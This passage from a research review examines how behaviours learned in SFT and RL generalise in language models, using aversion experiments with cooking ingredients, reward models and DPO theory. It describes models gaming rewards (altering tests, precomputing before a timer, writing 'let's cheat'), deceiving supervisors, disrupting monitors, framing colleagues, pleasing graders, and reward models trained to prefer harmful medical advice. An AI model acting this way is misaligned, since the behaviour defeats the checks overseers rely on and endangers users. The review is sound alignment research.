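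The model initially refused plain requests, so RL had almost nothing to penalise until the behaviour had spread to them. That would explain why the behaviour first spread and then narrowed, although the experiment was only one training run. Because the spread changed during training, two testers could reach opposite conclusions about how far the behaviour spreads if they tested different checkpoints of the same run.

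At the end of training, the model had evidently learned to respond to more than the specific trigger words. A paraphrase that avoided them also set off the behaviour, and versions that negated the opening set it off less.

The behaviour hardly spread to other framings, but all the models trained with the mathematical framing took harmful actions more often in simulated workplace tasks. The original gpt-oss-20b also lied more on an honesty test after the training, while the models that had first learned the written rules barely changed. The rate of openly malicious answers to ordinary questions stayed close to zero.

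The written rules included two preferences, one for a list of six cheeses and one for American companies and products. Later RL on other behaviours mostly left the cheese preference intact but often weakened the American one. In the control runs without a reward for harmful answers, the models still chose a listed cheese 90% to 99.7% of the time, but chose the American option only 19% to 89% of the time. Some of that range reflects different starting points. Even so, RL can weaken a preference unrelated to its reward, and two preferences learned from the same document can differ greatly in how well they survive.

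### Selfishness and wrong answers

In other experiments, researchers rewarded a model for one narrow behaviour and looked for changes in its general conduct. One experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to maximise a model's earnings over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then tested it with the Dictator Game, Social Value Orientation and a narcissism questionnaire. In the Dictator Game, one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. Social Value Orientation measures how someone weighs their own gains against another person's. Across these tests, the model was consistently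 more selfish and individualistic than before RL.

The Dictator Game is fairly close to the training task, so a model that had only learned to choose the largest payoff for itself would keep more of the money without any broader change in its preferences. The questionnaire is better evidence of broad spread because the model has to describe itself and has no payoff to maximise. However, the trained model is compared with the model before RL, so we can't tell whether any RL on games with payoffs would have a similar effect. Rewarding a second model for the two players' combined earnings would help to answer this, as the opposite team preferences did in Terry's sports experiment.

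In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding bad answers in RL can also produce the emergent misalignment that earlier sections described after SFT. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance, and trained control models with a grader that rewarded accurate answers. They tested the models on 44 prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

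Models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on, significantly so in many of the subjects. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the latest checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of the answers were incoherent. The size of the reported effect therefore depends partly on that 5% threshold.

They argue that the result is evidence about how readily general misalignment arises. In the SFT experiments, a model learned from answers that another model wrote under instructions to be wrong, and those answers might have conveyed a whole character. A reward carries far less information. If a single score per answer is enough to produce general misalignment, the model may already have had a representation of it that training could use, much as the maze training seems to have used an existing good-bad direction.

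Another possibility is that RL trains the model on text about a bad character that the model wrote itself. After RL for wrong answers, the models' written reasoning mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona", on substantially more prompts than after RL for correct ones. Taking on such a character is an effective way to write bad advice, and if the resulting answers score well, RL can reinforce the reasoning along with the advice.

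In the RL experiments, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas removing safety training had no meaningful effect in the SFT experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that initial behaviour matters more for on-policy methods, which fits with RL being able to reinforce only what a model already writes. But their SFT experiments used GPT-4o and their RL experiments used o3-mini, so the contrast may come from the models instead of the methods.

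Broad spread after RL is not confined to bad behaviour, as OpenAI also reports improvements beyond the training domains when RL rewards beneficial traits.

### Cheating on code

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model asked to fix a program might change the tests that check the fix. MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat this way during RL became broadly misaligned. Several groups have since tried similar experiments with open models, with conflicting results.

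| Experiment | Models | How the models came to know the hacks | Broad misalignment after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and others | Anthropic's own | Documents or the prompt | Strong and consistent across tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, the prompt or both | Some, but inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS | Found them during RL | About zero |
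| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS | Found them during RL | Near zero on ordinary questions, with slightly more harmful actions in workplace tasks |

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed Anthropic's design as closely as they could. They trained models on competitive programming problems with three known hacks. For some models, the prompt described the hacks, while others had first been trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. The table shows misaligned answers for several of the runs in which models learned to cheat.

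| Model | Source of the hacks | General questions | Questions about its aims and values | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
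| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |

The scenario about framing a colleague accounts for most of the misalignment in the Olmo models. Golechha and colleagues also give an average for each run, such as 12.8% for the first row, but an average is not very informative when the rate is 65% on one test and below 6% on the others. The averages are also too low. They equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because two dropped tests still count as zeros. Dividing by four would give 19% for the first row.

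In the runs with documents, some of this misalignment may come from supervised training on text about cheating rather than from RL. That training alone, before any RL, significantly raised the average for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. As a control for RL, Golechha and colleagues ran the same RL with the hacks disabled. Compared with this control, the larger Olmo model became significantly more misaligned after learning to cheat. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker because its control also drifted towards misalignment.

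In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the hints. Their models discovered the hacks themselves in coding tasks that the researchers had intended to be too varied for any single trick to solve. GPT-OSS 120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating.

Both models tried to cheat much more often than before on several benchmarks outside the training set, including one in which they play chess against a strong program. In another new task, the aim was to speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than the rules allowed. The model found a different trick and did the long calculations before the timer started.

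But the spread was uneven. The models cheated much more on software tasks than on others. They also failed to exploit some flaws that Yudelson and Ivanov thought were obvious and similar to the ones in training. Often a model tried one trick and then stopped. In a maze task, it could have found an exploit by searching the files for the program that computed the reward. It rarely looked there, but when it did, it used the exploit.

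Outside tasks with an evident score, almost nothing changed. Yudelson and Ivanov found no sign of change on the usual emergent misalignment questions or on questions about the models' goals. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant differences from the untrained model. Scores were about zero on the Anthropic study's tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour, except for one kind of failure that Kimi already showed before training.

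They tried to cause broader misalignment by adding a prompt that condemned cheating in the strongest terms, reasoning that a model that cheats anyway might learn to defy good instructions in general. Cheating fell temporarily, then recovered, but broader misalignment still did not appear. Both models do become misaligned after SFT on insecure code, so an inability to become misaligned does not explain the result.

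The more recent study by Khursheed and colleagues used some of the same coding environments. Cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new programming tasks and rose slightly on two others. Openly malicious answers to ordinary questions again stayed near zero. Some of the models lied more, but this also happened after RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so learning to cheat may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues found an intermediate effect, with reward hacking on real coding tasks increasing deception and sabotage of oversight but not causing broad misalignment.

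The variety of hacks is one possible explanation for the conflict, but the researchers disagree about whether more variety increases or reduces misalignment. Golechha and colleagues think a few memorable hacks encourage memorisation, while a greater variety might force a model to learn a general tendency to cheat and so produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model with many hacks may learn them as separate tools, while a model with only a few may come to treat cheating as part of its identity. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing their result, and that insufficient training would explain it equally well.

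The documents and hints are another possible explanation. A model given text that presents reward hacking as a single kind of misconduct may connect its own tricks with other misconduct, whereas a model that finds the tricks by trial and error may not. This explanation fits the order of the results in the table. However, Anthropic's models also became misaligned when they had only the prompt, so at least the documents are not essential.

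The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, may also affect how far a learned behaviour spreads. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo 32B, when trained with the penalty, often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Misalignment was more common when they trained it without the penalty, and the model then discussed the hack openly. This comparison rests on very few runs, and Yudelson and Ivanov found no broad misalignment although they used no penalty.

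The near-zero results are fairly convincing evidence against openly malicious behaviour in ordinary conversation. They are weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because misalignment can depend on context, as it did after SFT in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. General questions framed like the coding tasks would be a harder test for the reward-hacking models.

### Avoiding the trigger or pleasing the grader

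A model that stops using eggplant after RL may have learned to avoid eggplant, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Its recipes would look the same in training either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish such cases, and defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards.

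Telling a model about the grader in a prompt is unreliable because the model may suspect a trick. They therefore fine-tuned it on invented articles and papers that described the grader's preferences as fact. A single belief would not be enough, since a model that reads that graders reward some style of code might conclude that users like it too. So they made two copies of each model and trained them on opposite stories. In one, the grader rewards a feature $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its absence. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

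$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ is what the grader rewards, $D$ is what the other authority prefers, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's answers show the feature instead of its opposite. The feature might be one of two equivalent ways to write a repeated step in Python. If the first copy uses it in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model with a fixed preference for one way of writing the step would use it equally often in both copies, and its gap would be zero.

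Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the two authorities were the user and the developer, or either of them and a fictional law. This makes it unlikely that late checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents, because then these other gaps should have grown too.

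The result extended to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, but this belief made little difference to the early checkpoint. A model could therefore pass a test of aversion to lying and still become dishonest if it stopped believing that honesty earns reward.

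Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. A reward-hacking version of GPT-OSS 120B had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, against 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had less thoroughly learned to cheat changed much less. They also used SFT to train models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model sided most with the authority it had learned to flatter. SFT can thus produce a grader-pleasing model when the examples are chosen for that purpose, whereas in the o3 run the tendency grew during RL for general capabilities.

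Yudelson and Ivanov trained models of the same two types and thought that neither had acquired a general drive to maximise reward. This seems to conflict with the figure of 86, but the two studies tested different things. Højmark and colleagues told the model what the grader would reward, while several of Yudelson and Ivanov's tests required it to search for a way to score. A model that readily pursues a known reward but makes little effort to find an unknown one would produce both results.

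In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, the model that learned to respond to the opening paragraph also mentioned the grader in its reasoning. Before 94% of its harmful answers, it gave the grader's liking for full answers as a reason to comply. The opening paragraph itself mentions a grader, so this does not show that RL would produce the same reasoning with a neutral trigger. The paraphrase made the same claim about scoring in other words, so the model may have responded to it because it expected a good score rather than because the text was similar to the trained paragraph.

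An aversion and a tendency to please the grader should also spread differently. An aversion to eggplant would presumably extend strongly to aubergine, less to zucchini and even less to bread. A grader-pleasing model's behaviour would depend on what it believes the scoring rule is. If it believes that a program searches its recipes for the word "eggplant", it has no reason to avoid "aubergine". If it believes that the grader penalises the whole nightshade family, it might leave out tomatoes and potatoes as well. The contrastive method could distinguish the two by comparing two copies of the trained model, one that has read that graders now reward eggplant and one that has read the opposite. If both copies still avoid eggplant, the model has something closer to an aversion. However, the o3 run covered far more than one narrow behaviour, and a short run on recipes might not teach a model anything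 general about graders.

Signs of automatic grading may trigger misaligned behaviour. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B that used a steering vector derived from pairs of prompts, one saying that a program would grade the answers and the other that a person would evaluate them. Steering the model towards automatic grading made its behaviour less aligned. The post interprets this as evidence for split personas, in which a model behaves well in settings that resemble an alignment test and cheats in settings that resemble RL tasks. The evidence comes from one model and mainly one vector. If RL does produce such a split, tests of how far a behaviour spreads could produce different results for the same model depending on whether they look like automatically graded tasks or ordinary conversation.

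## When the signal is a learned reward or a pair of answers

A reward can come from a fixed rule, such as a program that marks down recipes containing the word "eggplant" and therefore gives an aubergine stew full marks. It can also come from a reward model, a language model trained to score answers, usually on pairs of answers with the better one labelled. With a reward model, the effect of RL on aubergine recipes depends partly on how the reward model scores them.

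Suppose a reward model gives every vegetable stew 2.0 points. Developers then train it on pairs in which the eggplant stew is always the worse one. Afterwards it gives −1.0 to an eggplant stew and −0.4 to an aubergine stew (the numbers are invented). The eggplant score has dropped by 3 and the aubergine score by 2.4, so the relative spread is 2.4/3, or 0.8, before any RL. During RL, each aubergine stew the trained model writes gets a low score of its own, so aubergine becomes a second trigger. If the finished model avoids aubergine, the spread may have happened entirely in the reward model. A tester can check this by having the reward model score the same recipes with only the vegetable's name changed.

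### Scores for single words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model with 2 billion parameters gave several spellings of "love" scores between 4.3 and 4.6, "felicity" 4.5 and "bliss" 3.9, while the average token got −5.3. These words have similar scores, but they come from a list of the highest-scoring tokens, which would leave out any synonym with a low score.

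Common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, this still held in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt. A reward model might therefore score eggplant and aubergine differently just because one word is rarer.

A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained model it was built from. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the one built on Gemma to variants of "Love". In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. They needed roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap in how the two scored words about achievement and relationships.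 With a few thousand recipe pairs, the score for aubergine would probably still depend heavily on word associations from pretraining.

### Explicit and implicit scores

There are two common ways to get a score out of a language model, and they treat synonyms differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them. An explicit reward model reads its score from the hidden representation, a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$ that the network computes after processing a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$:

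$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$$

Here $u$ is a learned list of weights. An implicit reward model has no such list, and its score comes from the probability that the model gives to the answer:

$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

DPO trains this second score, so the same model both scores answers and writes them. If it scores synonyms differently, the aversion has not spread from one to the other.

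Both kinds can start from the same model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the worse one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. To find out how one pair affects the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, Razin and colleagues assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, only $u$ then changes, and one small training step changes the score by

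$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g \; h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. The answers matter only through their representations. If the pair prefers a zucchini stew to an eggplant stew, an aubergine stew loses points when its representation aligns more closely with that of the eggplant stew.

In an implicit model with fixed representations, training changes the unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for each token and turns a representation into next-token probabilities. The general formula compares every token of one answer with every token of the other. For answers of a single token it reduces to

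$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g \beta^2 \,(h_{\bar x}\cdot h_x)\; c(\bar y)$$

$$c(\bar y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y = y^+] - \mathbb{1}[\bar y = y^-] + \pi_\theta(y^-\mid\bar x) - \pi_\theta(y^+\mid\bar x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has to name a vegetable, each name is one token, and the probabilities are 0.5 for eggplant, 0.3 for aubergine and 0.2 for zucchini. A pair that prefers zucchini to eggplant gives $c$ a value of 1.3 for zucchini, −0.7 for eggplant and +0.3 for aubergine. The step therefore makes the synonym more likely, because some of the probability that eggplant loses goes to aubergine. Once zucchini is more probable than eggplant, the sign reverses and aubergine falls, but every other word outside the pair falls by the same proportion. Meaning has no influence on the result.

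Razin and colleagues prove a version of this. If the representations are fixed, all training answers are one token long and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs, then an implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens with an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training. An explicit model can do better. It eventually ranks correctly every new pair that is ranked correctly by the shortest $u$ that separates the two answers in each training pair by at least one point. The explicit model will therefore group aubergine with eggplant if the representations do.

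Real training also changes the hidden representations, which gives an implicit model a way to respond to meaning. The theorem therefore does not show that DPO fails on synonyms in practice.

### Paraphrases and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training all the parameters of explicit and implicit models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and always treated the agreeing answers as better. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked them correctly 100% of the time, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction, much like the aubergine in the example.

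A model can easily memorise the wording of only eight answers. The next experiment used two large datasets and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations for models trained on chat, and a different set of mathematics answers for models trained on mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
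| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New subjects (mathematics, code) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subjects (chat, code) | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on new wording in both settings, but after training on chat the implicit ones did better on new subjects by ten points. Explicit models therefore do not always generalise better. Some of their 47-point lead on mathematics may also come from the format of the answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in the mathematics questions used for this comparison, the correct answer always appears in one format and the wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

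Implicit models can evidently learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both does not seem to explain their weakness. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but never produced a correct route themselves.

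Explicit models also did better in later work. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained explicit and implicit models from the same checkpoints with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and the explicit ones were better at judging newly generated answers. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, an implicit model scored 55.4 and explicit models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0, though these models had learned from different data.

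But wording also affects explicit models' scores. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased prompts and answers, a standard explicit model's accuracy fell by 5.0 points on ordinary chat and 11.8 on safety questions. They then trained a model with an extra penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. This reduced the falls to 1.4 and 3.9 points, but the fall on reasoning grew from 4.9 to 5.5.

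Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same explicit reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of its data and compared its accuracy on each pair of answers with and without that pair in training. On unseen pairs, the models relied too much on simple cues, such as an answer's length or whether it complied with the request. Relying on compliance could work against an aversion to aubergine, because if a user has an aubergine to use up, a recipe that includes it is the more compliant answer.

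### A thousand pairs of harmful advice

A reward model can also spread a preference much too far. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained two strong explicit reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the label always favoured the harmful answer. In one pair, about a two-year-old's first seizure, the sound answer said that she should see a doctor that day, and the harmful one said that a visit was usually unnecessary. The researchers matched the answers for length and hedging, and a different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, so a shared writing style is unlikely to explain the results.

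Before training, neither reward model ranked the harmful answer higher in any test pair. After training on medical advice, the Llama-based model ranked it higher in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other domains, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety. After training on financial advice, the figure was 97.3%.

The benign control used medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. The control model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of all test pairs, and in 19.4% when the researchers trained all its parameters instead of small add-on matrices. The polite answers tended to be vaguer and the harmful ones more reassuring, which may explain part of this rise. Most of the reversal still came from the harmful content.

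In the control, politeness training also cut the reward model's average preference for sound advice over harmful advice from 37 points to 3. After harmful training, the harmful answers led by 3 to 4 points. Training on almost any narrow preference may therefore shrink a reward model's other distinctions until a small change can reverse them. GRPO would partly hide this shrinkage, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which removes their scale.

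Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer across all eight domains.

| Model | Llama, financial | Llama, medical | Qwen, financial | Qwen, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model after SFT | 56.1% | 54.2% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
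| Language model after DPO | 71.2% | 66.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Reward model after training | 97.6% | 87.6% | 95.7% | 91.5% |

(Another table in the paper gives 95.5% for the first reward model.) The reward models changed more than any language model, but the two kinds of model have scores that are not equivalent. A language model counts as favouring an answer if that answer's tokens are more probable on average. DPO trains the change in probability from the original model, so it could raise the harmful answer's probability relative to the sound one's in nearly every pair without making the harmful answer more probable. DPO's effect also varied between models, as it did for risk aversion.

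Training can change how a model ranks supplied answers without changing what it writes. On the open-ended questions common in studies of emergent misalignment, 1.2% to 8% of the SFT models' answers were misaligned, while none of the DPO models' 800 answers were.

The reward models' preference for harm also weakened as questions moved further from advice. The financially trained Llama model was given pairs of answers to the same open-ended questions. It chose the harmful answer 90% of the time when the user was fed up with a husband, 68% for making quick money, 18% for ruling the world and 3% for historical dinner guests. The average was 37%, compared with 17% after medical training. The two models lost only about 5 points overall on a standard benchmark, so a developer who checked the total score could easily miss the problem. Puri and Prakash ran nearly every configuration only once and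 did not train a language model against the altered reward models.

### Punished passwords

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested what a model learns from text that training only ever penalises. He first taught a small Pythia model to write random passwords, each with 16 tokens from a set of 26, after the word "regular". He then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords extremely unlikely after that word. In the last phase, he trained the model to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalty after "regular" continued. The other 128 passwords appeared only as text to avoid.

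After "reverse", these 128 also became slightly more likely. The probability of each correct token rose 13%, from the chance level of about 3.8% to 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, that makes a whole password about seven times as likely as a random guess, which is still a negligible chance. The random passwords, which training had never penalised, did not become more likely. The penalty had evidently left some information about the forbidden passwords in the model, and training it to produce most of them partly carried over to the rest.

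The effect appeared only in some models, only with the two opening words, and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords were held back. Roger also had to freeze half of the network during the penalty phase. The 13% is the highest value reached during the last phase, not a stable final result. Roger used DPO because memorising the passwords with RL would have taken much longer. Roger expected long RL runs to have the same effect but did not try them.

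Random strings also differ from the text that is usually penalised when a model is trained to avoid something. Eggplant stew, for example, is a plausible answer to a request for dinner ideas, and *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible but incorrect outputs are especially effective as negative examples.

The passwords had no synonyms, so the experiment cannot show whether penalising "eggplant" affects "aubergine". The 128 shared a history of being penalised together with the others. If a developer trains a model to avoid eggplant, shrimp and cilantro and later trains it to use eggplant and shrimp again, cilantro may start to reappear too, although it resembles neither.

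## The same behaviour trained both ways

No published experiment appears to train the same aversion or preference by both SFT and RL and test it on related inputs at increasing distances from the training examples. Xue and colleagues came close. They trained an uncensored Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, by SFT and by RL with a rule-based reward, and they had harmless requests at several distances from the training text. But their table of refusals by distance covers only SFT and the variant in which a refusal follows a few words of apparent compliance.

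Other studies test only one of the two methods. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) used SFT to train two Qwen models to write short summaries when asked for a terse one and long summaries when asked for a verbose one. In 2% of the terse examples, the request was instead "Briefly summarize the above text" and the summary was long. The behaviour spread to synonyms of "briefly" that were not in the altered examples, and these produced summaries nearly as long as those for the verbose request. The altered examples do not explain the whole effect, because models trained without them also wrote longer summaries for these synonyms, though the increase was much smaller. Shared wording may also have helped the behaviour spread, because the test requests kept the rest of the trained sentence.

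Khursheed and colleagues found that a behaviour rewarded with RL under one framing spread somewhat to a similar framing and barely to others. This result cannot be compared directly with the SFT result, because the models, behaviours and triggers all differ. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) does compare SFT with GRPO at matched numbers of training steps, but for removing a behaviour triggered by a cue.

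### Five banned ingredients

The most direct comparison of the two methods for an aversion is Agarwal's recipe experiment, in which Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The dishes came from a list of 1,000 covering more than 20 cuisines. Agarwal kept 100 for testing, including some from cuisines that were rare in training, such as Filipino and Polish.

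For the SFT arm, the untrained model wrote a recipe for each of the other 900 dishes, and a program replaced every banned ingredient with a fixed substitute. Garlic became asafoetida, butter became olive oil, heavy cream became coconut cream, soy sauce became coconut aminos and sugar became maple syrup. The model then trained on the edited recipes for three passes. The prompts were recipe requests that never mentioned a ban. Apart from the substitutions, the text was the model's own, so the examples did not introduce another writer's style.

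The GRPO arm made one pass over 300 dishes, and the model wrote eight recipes for each. The reward was the share of the five ingredients that a recipe left out, so a recipe that used only garlic and butter of the five scored 0.6. An empty or very short answer scored 0, which kept the model from earning reward by writing little or nothing. For 38% to 50% of the dishes, all eight recipes got the same score and the model learned nothing from them. Roughly 1,200 to 1,500 recipes therefore contributed to the RL updates, while the SFT arm trained on 900 recipes three times each.

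Agarwal then asked four questions about each of the 100 test dishes. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Question, abridged | What the score counts | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use to cook this? | Lists with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a professional chef typically use? | Lists with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
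| What would you use, and what would a chef add that you would avoid? | Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which would a chef use and you not? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The two methods taught the aversion about equally well, which makes the second row easier to interpret. The first row implies that the share of lists with at least one banned ingredient fell from 96% to about 10% after SFT and 8% after GRPO. On the question about a chef, the fall was 57 percentage points after SFT and 79 after GRPO. Dividing the second change by the first gives a relative spread of 0.67 for SFT and 0.90 for GRPO, or 0.59 and 0.79 on the log-odds scale. RL spread the aversion further on both scales, and the gap between the methods is large compared with the differences between runs.

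The behaviour spread across framings, from what the model would cook to what someone else would cook. This spread is unwanted, because a user who asks what goes into a traditional French sauce should hear about butter. The result goes against what one might expect from the studies of forgetting, in which RL disturbed a model's other abilities less than SFT did. It also occurred even though this GRPO run included a KL penalty.

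The last two rows partly measure again whether the model avoids the banned ingredients, because both questions require it to name them. A model that has stopped writing "garlic" will do badly even if it could otherwise describe its habits. Agarwal added 20 examples to the SFT data in which the model lists all five ingredients as ones it avoids. The score in the third row stayed at 0.16 and the score in the fourth rose from 19% to 43%, but the share of lists free of all five ingredients fell from 90% to 78%.

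Agarwal attributes the difference to what each method trains on. SFT trains on whole recipes, which contain a lot of ordinary culinary knowledge, whereas the RL reward depends only on whether five names are present. Agarwal also notes that the reward penalises those names in any context. That cannot explain the difference by itself, because neither method trained on questions about chefs, and the SFT data had no examples showing that a chef may use butter.

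The substitutes are another possible explanation. SFT taught the model what to write in place of butter, while GRPO only taught it that butter lowers the score. A second SFT arm could separate the two effects by training on recipes that the untrained model wrote without any of the five. If the model produces such a recipe about 4% of the time, as it did with ingredient lists, collecting 900 would take over 20,000 attempts, and it might never produce one for some dishes.

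The experiment is also limited because it covers one small model, uses only one wording for each test question, and set the learning rate twice as high for SFT as for GRPO. The part of the paper on the model's internal activity also seems to describe a different model. Garlic was absent from only 19% of the recipes in that part, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. We therefore can't use that part to determine how either method stored the aversion.

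Above all, Agarwal scored only the five banned ingredients, so nobody knows whether the models also used fewer shallots or less margarine, fish sauce or honey. Agarwal's code is public, and counting these ingredients in all three models' answers would take little extra work. However, the SFT examples use maple syrup wherever sugar would have been, so honey might disappear only because maple syrup replaced it. A tester would also have to decide which ingredients count as untrained. Agarwal detected ingredients by matching strings, and a program that looks for "butter" anywhere in a recipe will also count peanut butter and perhaps butternut squash, which would make those foods triggers in the RL arm too.

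### An aversion for the first person only

Agarwal next tried to confine the aversion to the model's own choices. For each dish, the model wrote one group of answers about which ingredients it would use and another about which a chef would use. Agarwal rewarded the model for leaving out the banned ingredients in answers about itself and for including them in answers about a chef. Advantages were computed within each group, so each answer about a chef was compared only with other answers about a chef.

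The attempt failed. After training, only 3% of the model's own lists contained none of the five ingredients, and 91% of its lists for a chef contained at least one. Agarwal concludes that the model had learned to include the banned ingredients almost everywhere. But the untrained model scored 4% and 93% on the same questions, so the training may have had no lasting effect.

During training, the reward for the model's own lists tended to rise when the reward for its chef lists fell, with a correlation of about −0.85 between their 25-step averages. Agarwal takes this as a sign that the model was swinging between the two behaviours. If so, each update carried over to the other framing, which would be direct evidence of spread under RL. However, some of the correlation would appear even in a model that never changed, because a dish that needs none of the five ingredients, such as plain salmon,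 raises the reward for leaving them out and lowers the reward for including them.

RL can tie a behaviour to a framing under better conditions. Khursheed and colleagues did this by rewarding harmful answers only under a mathematical framing. Their model had 20 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and the matrices added for training had more capacity, with four times the rank. The framings were also easier to tell apart, because a mathematics problem looks quite unlike a plain request, whereas Agarwal's two questions differ mainly in whether they ask about "you" or "a chef".

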